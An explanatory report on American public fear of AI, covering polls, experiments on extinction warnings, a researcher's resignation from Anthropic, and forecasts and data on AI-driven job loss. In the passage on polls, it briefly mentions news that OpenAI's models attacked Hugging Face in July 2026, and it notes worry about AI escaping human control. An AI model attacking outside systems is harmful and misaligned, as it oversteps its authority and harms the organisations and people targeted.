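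Distrust of AI companies is an especially plausible explanation for young adults' negative views of AI. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Either change could have come first, because people who decide that AI is harmful will naturally trust the businesses using it less. Among all adults, trust was higher in 2026 than in 2023, yet about the same share thought AI did more harm than good in both years.

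The public distrusts the leaders of AI companies but doesn't dismiss their warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. Yet about half of those in *Politico*'s poll thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed it, and only 26% thought they were marketing their products. It is reasonable to hold both views, because a person who considers these executives reckless has more cause to worry when they describe what they are building.

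Disputes over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, came too late to explain public fear of AI in 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites three independent trackers that found public opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity rates. But *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans surveyed from 17 to 23 February already thought AI was advancing too quickly. Anger about electricity bills may have made people more willing to listen to other complaints about AI.

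News that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 should have increased the fear of losing control. The clearest before-and-after comparison is from Quinnipiac, which asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives rather than about control. In September, 53% of Americans expected more harm than good, little different from March. Concern about AI escaping control could have risen without changing that answer. But the attack can't have influenced the 63% who already thought in October 2025 that AI was likely to outgrow human control.

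Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic about AI and trust their governments most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Trust could explain the difference, but so could campaigns, since most of the groups warning about AI work in English, or economic growth, since people in fast-growing countries may expect new technology to make them richer.

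ChatGPT is the most likely main cause of the 2023 rise, because it gave people something to try and to read about. The later rise among young adults is more consistent with worry about work and distrust of business than with a national campaign. But polls that compare groups can't prove either explanation. To do that, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly and record what they watched, what happened to their jobs and which AI tools they used. Alternatively, they could show messages to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who saw none.

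### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics also think extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and faked pornography. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that AI policy should rest on relevant research, and that too much of the published research comes from company laboratories or industry-funded academic groups.

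In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of existential risk helped the industry avoid regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1950s answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies do the reverse, raising many possible future dangers to make present ones look small. He points out that official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and moments later praised voluntary rules the companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

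That sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023, and it gave officials their own reason to think about more powerful AI. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the present harms of automated decisions, so he too is competing for legislators' attention. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher's reply to a similar complaint in the *Nature* editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but deny that anyone has shown extinction talk to be the cause.

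Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that warnings of extinction distract ordinary people from AI's present harms. If it is true, people who have just read such warnings should take present harms less seriously than people who have not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run in February, May and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

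The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

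The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

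The asterisks mark results that could too easily have arisen by chance, once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, a 5% significance threshold without the correction would produce three or four false discoveries on average.

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not reliably make them care less about present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold. In the third study, which was larger, there was a small change in the other direction. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, though the studies could have missed a small one. All the groups in the third study, including the one that read about extinction,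 thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

The experiments measured citizens' concern. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with time for six hearings has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly argues that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's accusation is about legislators, so Hoes and Gilardi have not refuted it. Someone could test it by counting hearings, research grants and clauses in bills before and after the warnings of 2023.

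The experiments also provide evidence that messages can create some fear. Seeing five headlines moved people's answers by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants answered after a single exposure, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week, or how much larger it would be for someone who sees such headlines every day.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal message may move people further. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views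 before and after the event.

About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. Those 89 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies went ahead largely unhindered. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median exaggerates the change. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median could therefore only move from one midpoint to another, and a few people switching to the next range could move it by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

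Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The experts may have already heard every argument, or they may have seen weaknesses that newcomers missed, but ten people are too few to tell.

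The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. In a separate 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about extinction, without the assumption that companies would go unhindered, was 5%.

Kestin and Soares didn't survey a comparison group at a different talk. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and knew what answer he hoped for. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits and published the breakdown that makes the headline figure look smaller. It's plausible from their results that an hour of argument can raise newcomers' fear, at least for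 the evening, but we can't tell from them whether the newcomers were misled or had learned something.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, but he did not call it fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He gave up money as well as a job by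 resigning, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

Colleagues who were still at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems pursue what people intend (alignment), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two of the company's safety researchers, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

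Coxon was repeating what better-known people had already said. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which drew about a million views in 48 hours. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days.

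Lichtenberg also writes as if more than 100 million accounts had endorsed the message. A view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, and one person can account for several. Some viewers must have disagreed or scrolled past.

Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the US had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). By the following Monday, the heads of the largest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace and Trump had called the fear a hoax.

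### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was right. When Hinton resigned, few people were angry about data centres. By September 2026, more than 70% of Americans opposed having one built near them, and governors of both parties had moved to restrict them. Coxon also wrote two months after AI models had attacked a real company and two months before an election, and a serving colleague had put a frightening number on his warning. Nobody can tell from a single episode how much each of these contributed.

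Chance may have mattered too. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. In eight separate groups, people could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups, although the best rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. Songs with an early lead drew more listeners, which increased their lead. A post on X can spread in a similar way if a few popular accounts share it in its first hour.

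In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how the same process works on beliefs about danger, and called it an availability cascade. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Hearing about a danger makes it easier to call to mind, so listeners think it more likely and talk about it themselves, which affects the next listeners in the same way. Others join in because they don't want to seem ignorant or heartless, and people with doubts keep quiet.

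A cascade can spread a false warning or a true one. In 1954 thousands of people around Seattle discovered tiny pits in their car windscreens, and some blamed nuclear tests. Most of the pits were ordinary wear that nobody had looked for until newspapers wrote about it. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning, and the phrase "ozone hole" helped spread the alarm around the world. The danger was real, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals responsible.

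People in a cascade mistakenly count copies as separate evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and should double the odds for each warning from someone who has examined the evidence independently. Ten such warnings would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability above 99%. If nine of the ten people were only repeating the first, the listener should double the odds just once, which raises the probability to about 18%. The listener may be unable to tell which case applies.

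Millions of reposts are therefore almost no evidence that Coxon was right. Support from Hubinger, Marks and Benton is stronger evidence, because they know from their own work how well Anthropic can control its models, although colleagues who share an office and many assumptions aren't fully independent. Posts claiming that the danger is only marketing are weak evidence for the same reason as the reposts, since many of the people writing them are also repeating what they have read.

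The episode had little visible effect on broad measures of public opinion. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In a poll published a month after Coxon's post, 64% thought it was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two questions differ slightly, which could hide a small change. About eight in ten also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Coxon may have changed how much people care. Only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues in June, and asking the question again would show whether that has changed.

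## How forecasts of job loss are made and how they have fared

In the past few years people have read that computers could take over 47% of American jobs, that the true figure was nearer 9%, and that the world will have 89 million more jobs by 2032. These numbers are hard to compare because they count different things. None of them is a forecast of unemployment, although many readers read the 47% figure as one.

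### From what AI can do to who loses work

Several things have to happen before AI makes large numbers of people unemployed:

1. AI becomes able to do some of the tasks in a job.
2. Using AI for those tasks becomes cheaper than paying a person, including the cost of setting it up and checking its work.
3. Employers adopt it.
4. Customers don't respond to lower prices by buying so much more that employers need as many workers as before.
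5. The workers who lose their jobs don't find others, including in kinds of work that don't exist yet.

In *How will AI impact the labor market*, a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026, Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of AI at MIT, describes obstacles to automating work at a doctor's office. He says AI could check patients in, but once a patient wants medical advice, the system needs private records, and somebody has to arrange safe access to them. Even then, the system might have to be so accurate that it costs more to run than it saves. Thompson says that in the 1980s people identified many routine tasks that computers could do, and that employers have automated only a fraction of them.

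The largest numbers in the news usually come from step 1. Economists call a job "exposed" if AI could do or speed up a good share of its tasks. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites its estimate that roughly 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed, and about 60% in advanced economies (Georgieva, 2026, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*). She has also said that AI might augment, downgrade or eliminate these jobs (Liu, 2026, *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*). A radiologist whose software drafts her reports is therefore exposed whether she is laid off or gets a raise. Georgieva thinks it is too early to predict the toll on employment.

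Estimates of job loss are much smaller than estimates of how much work AI could automate. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) estimated that AI could automate tasks making up 25% of American work hours but would displace 6–7% of workers over about ten years.

### When cheaper work means more workers

Step 4 is the easiest to forget. If AI takes over 30% of the work at a 100-person translation agency at almost no cost, the agency needs only 70 translators to produce the same number of pages. If wages are its only cost and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, its price also falls by 30%, and customers order more pages. The size of that increase depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

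Call the share of work that AI does *a* and the elasticity *e*. The labour needed for each page falls to (1 − a) of what it was, and the number of pages ordered rises to (1 − a)^(−e) times what it was. Multiplying the two gives:

employment = 100 × (1 − a)^(1 − e)

| Elasticity (e) | Pages ordered, if 100 before | Translators needed, if 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 84 |
| 1 | 143 | 100 |
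| 1.5 | 171 | 120 |

The same software eliminates 16 translators' jobs in one case and creates 20 jobs in another. A forecaster who knows exactly what AI can do still can't tell which will happen without knowing how customers will respond.

Employment has grown in some industries after automation and fallen in others. Over the 19th century, machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the United States, yet the number of factory weavers grew because people who had owned very few clothes bought many more. Farm employment fell, since people can eat only so much. Tom Lee, an investment researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), says farm work fell from 40% of the American workforce to 2%. He credits frozen food, though tractors and fertiliser surely did more. Most of the displaced farm workers or their children found other work (step 5).

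The formula leaves out rent, the cost of the AI, and any savings the agency keeps as profit, which it may do if it has few competitors. It also holds wages fixed and is based on customers responding as strongly to later price cuts as to the first. With AI doing 90% of the work and an elasticity of 1.5, it gives 316 translators, but customers would have to order about 32 times as many pages. If AI does all the work, the agency needs no translators, however many pages it sells.

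Pay can also move in the opposite direction from the number of jobs, so counting jobs alone can give the wrong idea of which workers gained. Neil Thompson, who has worked on this with the economist David Autor, compares taxi drivers with proofreaders. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the job, so there are now more drivers, and they earn less. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, and there are now fewer proofreaders, who earn more.

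### Forecasts that went wrong

People have repeatedly predicted that machines would cause mass unemployment. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers and automatic machinery would soon need less and less human labour. American unemployment fell from 5.2% that year to 3.5% in 1969.

In its listing for a 1978 programme on the microprocessor, the BBC said the chip would "cost millions of jobs" (Chicago Booth Review, 2026, *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*). British unemployment did roughly double by the mid-1980s, but economists mostly blame recession, high interest rates and the decline of heavy industry, so the forecast may have seemed to come true for reasons unrelated to its argument.

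The 47% figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier on those labels, using official ratings of how much each occupation requires abilities such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. The classifier estimated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne classed every occupation above 70% as high risk, and those occupations employed 47% of American workers. They thought automation might become possible within a decade or two, but didn't estimate how many jobs employers would automate, so their forecast covers only step 1.

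Three years later, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) estimated that an average of 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Their estimate was lower than Frey and Osborne's because they scored individual workers by the tasks they did instead of giving everyone in an occupation the same score, not because they expected less of computers.

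Estimates of job loss depend heavily on whether a method scores whole occupations or each person's tasks. If bookkeeping scores 98%, Frey and Osborne's method counts every bookkeeper as high risk. But some bookkeepers spend much of the week advising clients or sorting out disputes, and they no longer count as high risk when each person's tasks are scored. A cut-off exaggerates the difference, because a job at 71% is counted in full while one at 69% is left out. A later study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put about 14% of jobs at high risk, according to GeekWire.

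Since 2013 the United States has added more than 20 million jobs, and unemployment has fallen from over 7% to 4.3% in January 2026. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of automation, but there are more of them now than in 2013. These figures refute the reading of 47% as a forecast of unemployment. They don't strictly refute a claim about what computers could do, and two decades won't have passed until 2033.

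Frey and Osborne made automation look more imminent than it was, and they also misjudged which jobs were safe. They treated creativity as a barrier to automation and put graphic designers' risk at only 8%. By January 2025, employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) placed graphic designers just outside the ten fastest-declining jobs.

### What executives predict

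In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Other executives have been vaguer. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear and that Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, says AI "will eliminate jobs".

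Amodei didn't publish an economic model, so nobody can check what he assumes about adoption, prices or new work. He sees unreleased AI models before almost anyone else, which makes him worth listening to on step 1 but gives him no advantage on the later steps. But his forecast is testable. It will be wrong if unemployment stays below 10% until May 2030. In an American labour force of about 170 million, 10% unemployment would mean about 17 million people out of work, nearly 10 million more than at the 4.3% rate of January 2026.

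### Goldman Sachs and the difference between gross and net

Goldman Sachs's estimate is also in the millions, but it means something very different. Its economist Joseph Briggs assumes that AI will eventually make the economy 15% more productive, and uses past technologies to estimate how many workers that gain would displace. According to *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, 赵's Chinese-language account of Briggs's October note, each 1% productivity gain from new technology has pushed an extra 0.5–0.6% of workers out of their jobs and lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

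Multiplying by 15 gives Goldman's forecast. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that up to 9% of workers would be displaced and slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. In August 2025 Briggs had estimated 6–7%, using the same 15%. The estimate rose because the newer method counts everyone who leaves a job, including people who find another quickly and add little to unemployment, not because Goldman's opinion of AI rose.

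Nine per cent of workers is about 15 million people, but Briggs's forecast is milder than Amodei's because it spreads the losses over ten years. The figure is also gross, meaning that it counts jobs lost without subtracting jobs found. If 1.5 million people lost their jobs each year and each took six months to find work, about 750,000 of them would be unemployed at any one time, or 0.4% of the labour force. Briggs expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. The speed of displacement matters as much as the number of people displaced. If the same 15 million lost their jobs within two years and took a year to find new ones, unemployment would rise by more than four points.

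Briggs isn't worried about permanent job loss. He said on Goldman's podcast that American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and destroy about 29 million, so creating jobs just 5% faster (1.5 million more a year) would absorb everyone AI displaces. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu replied on the same podcast that no law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. He said job creation has mostly fallen short for American workers without a college degree since the late 1970s, and both their wages and their employment have suffered. Acemoglu expects a net loss of jobs within five years, but of less than 2–4%.

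Briggs also found that companies tend to wait until recessions to automate. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. He also looked at 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard, including typists, travel agents and photo processors. Their employment fell by about 25% on average over five years, and by an extra 4% for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

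This gives Goldman an explanation for why, in the words of a *Fortune* headline, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The explanation fits the history, but it makes the forecast harder to test. A year without the predicted layoffs counts as a delay, and companies lay people off in a recession with or without AI.

### Eighty-nine million more jobs

*The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (World Economic Forum, 2026), published on 3 December, draws on a survey of more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies. They expect a net gain of 89 million jobs by 2032. *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) breaks this figure down into 217 million jobs created and 128 million displaced.

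The World Economic Forum (WEF) forecasts a net gain of 89 million jobs by 2032, but AI accounts for almost none of it. Employers expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网, in *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026). The largest gains are 12 million jobs for farm workers, 10 million for construction workers and 8 million for nurses. In the January 2025 edition of the WEF report, which looked ahead to 2030, employers expected AI to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. The number of jobs they expect AI to displace has therefore doubled in less than two years, while the forecast net gain has risen from 78 million to 89 million.

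For the 2025 edition, the Forum asked employers which roles would grow or shrink in their own organisations, then used international employment data to scale up the answers. Employers know their own plans better than an outside economist, but they can't report the plans of companies that don't exist yet, and they may not foresee what AI will be able to do in 2032.

### What economists expect

Economists used to be close to dismissive about AI's threat to jobs, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. With answers weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. But more than half thought AI would reduce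 the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, forecasters with a record of accuracy and members of the public. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked for numerical estimates of how each would affect the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was about 62% at the time.

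If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects labour force participation to fall to 55% by 2050. If progress is slow, the median forecast is a fall to 59.2%, mostly because the population is ageing. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, the gap of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. The economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance. If it happens, their combined forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that participation will fall below 45% by 2050, lower than any level in modern American records.

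Open Philanthropy, the biggest of the donors David Sacks blames for public fear of AI, paid for this survey, but the results contain little that would frighten people.

The economists disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. For example, two of them could agree that an AI system could do an accountant's job but disagree about whether accountants would lose their jobs.

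| Forecast | Figure | What it counts | How far along the chain it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, in Georgieva | 40% of jobs worldwide | Jobs AI could change, for better or worse | Step 1 |
| Frey and Osborne | 47% of US jobs | Jobs in occupations that computers might be able to take over | Step 1 |
| Briggs, in Lichtenberg | Up to 9% of US workers | Gross displacement during the transition to AI | Steps 1–4, by analogy with past technologies |
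| World Economic Forum | 89 million more jobs by 2032 | Net change from all causes | All five, as far as large employers can foresee |
| Karger and colleagues | About 10 million fewer US workers by 2050, if AI progress is rapid | Net change due to AI | All five, by expert judgement |
| Amodei | 10–20% US unemployment by 2030 | Net result | All five, with no published reasoning for each |

### Why past errors may not settle the matter

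The failed forecasts are a good reason to doubt the next one, but they don't prove it wrong. Horses remained in use through a century of new machines. Railways even created work for them, hauling goods to and from stations. The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at about 26 million around 1915, then fell to about 3 million by 1960, once engines could do nearly everything a horse was kept for. The comparison is limited because people, unlike horses, can retrain, vote and own shares. But it shows that a long record of surviving new technologies can end when a new one can do the whole job.

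AI covers more kinds of work than the loom or the spreadsheet did, and it is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had met it on 41.3%.

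An increase like that can change an employer's decision suddenly. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking it costs $100. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. With a 2.5% success rate, trying AI first costs $705 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. With a 41.3% success rate, it costs $472. At these prices, AI starts saving money once its success rate passes 20%, and freelancers might notice very little until then.

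METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR reported a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which amounts to roughly tenfold growth in a year.

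These results make some recent forecasts look dated. In Karger and colleagues' slow scenario, to which the economists gave a 39% chance, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In 2026, models were already completing half of the METR tasks that take people much longer than a day, and METR's tasks are largely software. The scenarios also covered robots, to which this comparison does not apply.

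Economists who expect modest effects mostly accept that AI is improving fast, but they point to the bottlenecks after step 1. A worker who gets a task right half the time would not keep a job for long. Neil Thompson says AI does many things but unreliably, while a spreadsheet does one narrow thing almost perfectly. Most office work also doesn't arrive neatly described with the files attached, as freelance projects do. Only 23% of American workplaces use AI in any of their regular work, according to 赵. Acemoglu thinks most employers are waiting for something as easy to use as Microsoft Office.

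Bottlenecks can also protect the people who work at them. If AI does 90% of a job for free, a worker can produce up to ten times as much, and employers pay her for the remaining 10%, which still takes her time. If AI does 99%, she can produce up to a hundred times as much, and there may not be enough customers to keep all her colleagues busy. If AI does the whole job, the bottleneck no longer protects her.

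Economists also reply that technology creates work nobody had imagined. Briggs's team attributes about 85% of American job growth over the past 80 years to new kinds of positions that technology made possible. More than 6 million Americans now work in computer occupations that didn't exist 30 or 40 years ago, according to Fortune. This is a strong reply when a technology can do only old tasks. But a sufficiently general AI might learn the new tasks as quickly as people do, in which case history would be a poor guide. Acemoglu says about half of the work in the American economy is physical, so much depends on robots, which he calls the biggest wildcard.

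## What employment data show so far

The US unemployment rate fell to 4% in November 2026, but employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The two figures come from different surveys, one of households and one of employers. The employer survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs either way, so the true figure could easily be a gain. Employers had added 165,000 jobs in October (Blake, *List of companies laying off employees in December*, 2026).

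Unemployment has stayed below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). ChatGPT came out more than a year into that period, so AI has not caused mass unemployment. But the national rate can stay low while a small group does badly, and it doesn't count young people who have stopped looking for work. To find out whether AI is hurting particular workers, economists need records that include people's ages and occupations.

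### How researchers look for AI's effect

To estimate AI's effect on jobs, researchers score each occupation's exposure to AI and compare employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They use the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, which nobody can observe. If jobs for young customer service agents fell by 5% while jobs for young nursing aides rose by 5%, a general slowdown that hit both groups equally couldn't explain the difference.

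Comparing age groups within an occupation rules out causes that affect the whole occupation. If call centres are closing because customers have stopped phoning, 45-year-old agents should lose work as well as younger ones. Comparing people within the same company rules out problems specific to that company, such as a bank's bad loans.

These comparisons still can't separate AI from anything else that hit exposed young workers especially hard after 2022. Several other things changed at about the same time:

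- The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand.
- Many of those companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Amazon described its own cuts as a reversal of that hiring, according to an opinion piece in The Globe and Mail.
- From 2022, American tax law made companies deduct the cost of developing software over several years instead of at once, so employing programmers became more expensive. Congress reversed this for work done in the United States in July 2025.
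- Companies that had learned to manage people remotely could hire programmers in cheaper countries.
- Working from home may make companies less willing to hire young people, according to research that Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, describes.

All of these could affect programmers and other office workers, who also hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI.

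### A 19% gap among young Americans

The most detailed American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at companies with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

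The study divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022).

The 19% figure is therefore not a 19% loss of jobs. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 barely changed:

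| Workers aged 22–25 | Share of the age group in November 2022 | Change by June 2026 | Effect on the age group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the two most exposed groups | 57% | −11% | −6 points |
| In the three least exposed groups | 43% | +10% | +4 points |
| All | 100% | −2% | −2 points |

The gap shows up even less in total employment, because people aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs in the sample. Exposed jobs for that age group were therefore at most 5.7% of all jobs in 2022, and falling behind by 21 points amounts to at most 1.2% of the total. Over the same period, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations across all ages. National figures can therefore look healthy while young graduates find it much harder to get a first job in their field.

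Employers mostly produced the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than firing them. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs in both kinds of occupation, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed ones.

The economists also used data from Anthropic on how people use its chatbot, Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly get Claude to do a task for them, but not in the same way where users mostly work on the task with Claude. High interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference. A team largely from OpenAI created the study's main exposure scores, and AI companies have an interest in making their products look capable. But the payroll records come from ADP, and the gap also appears with other researchers' exposure scores.

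### Whether something else explains the gap

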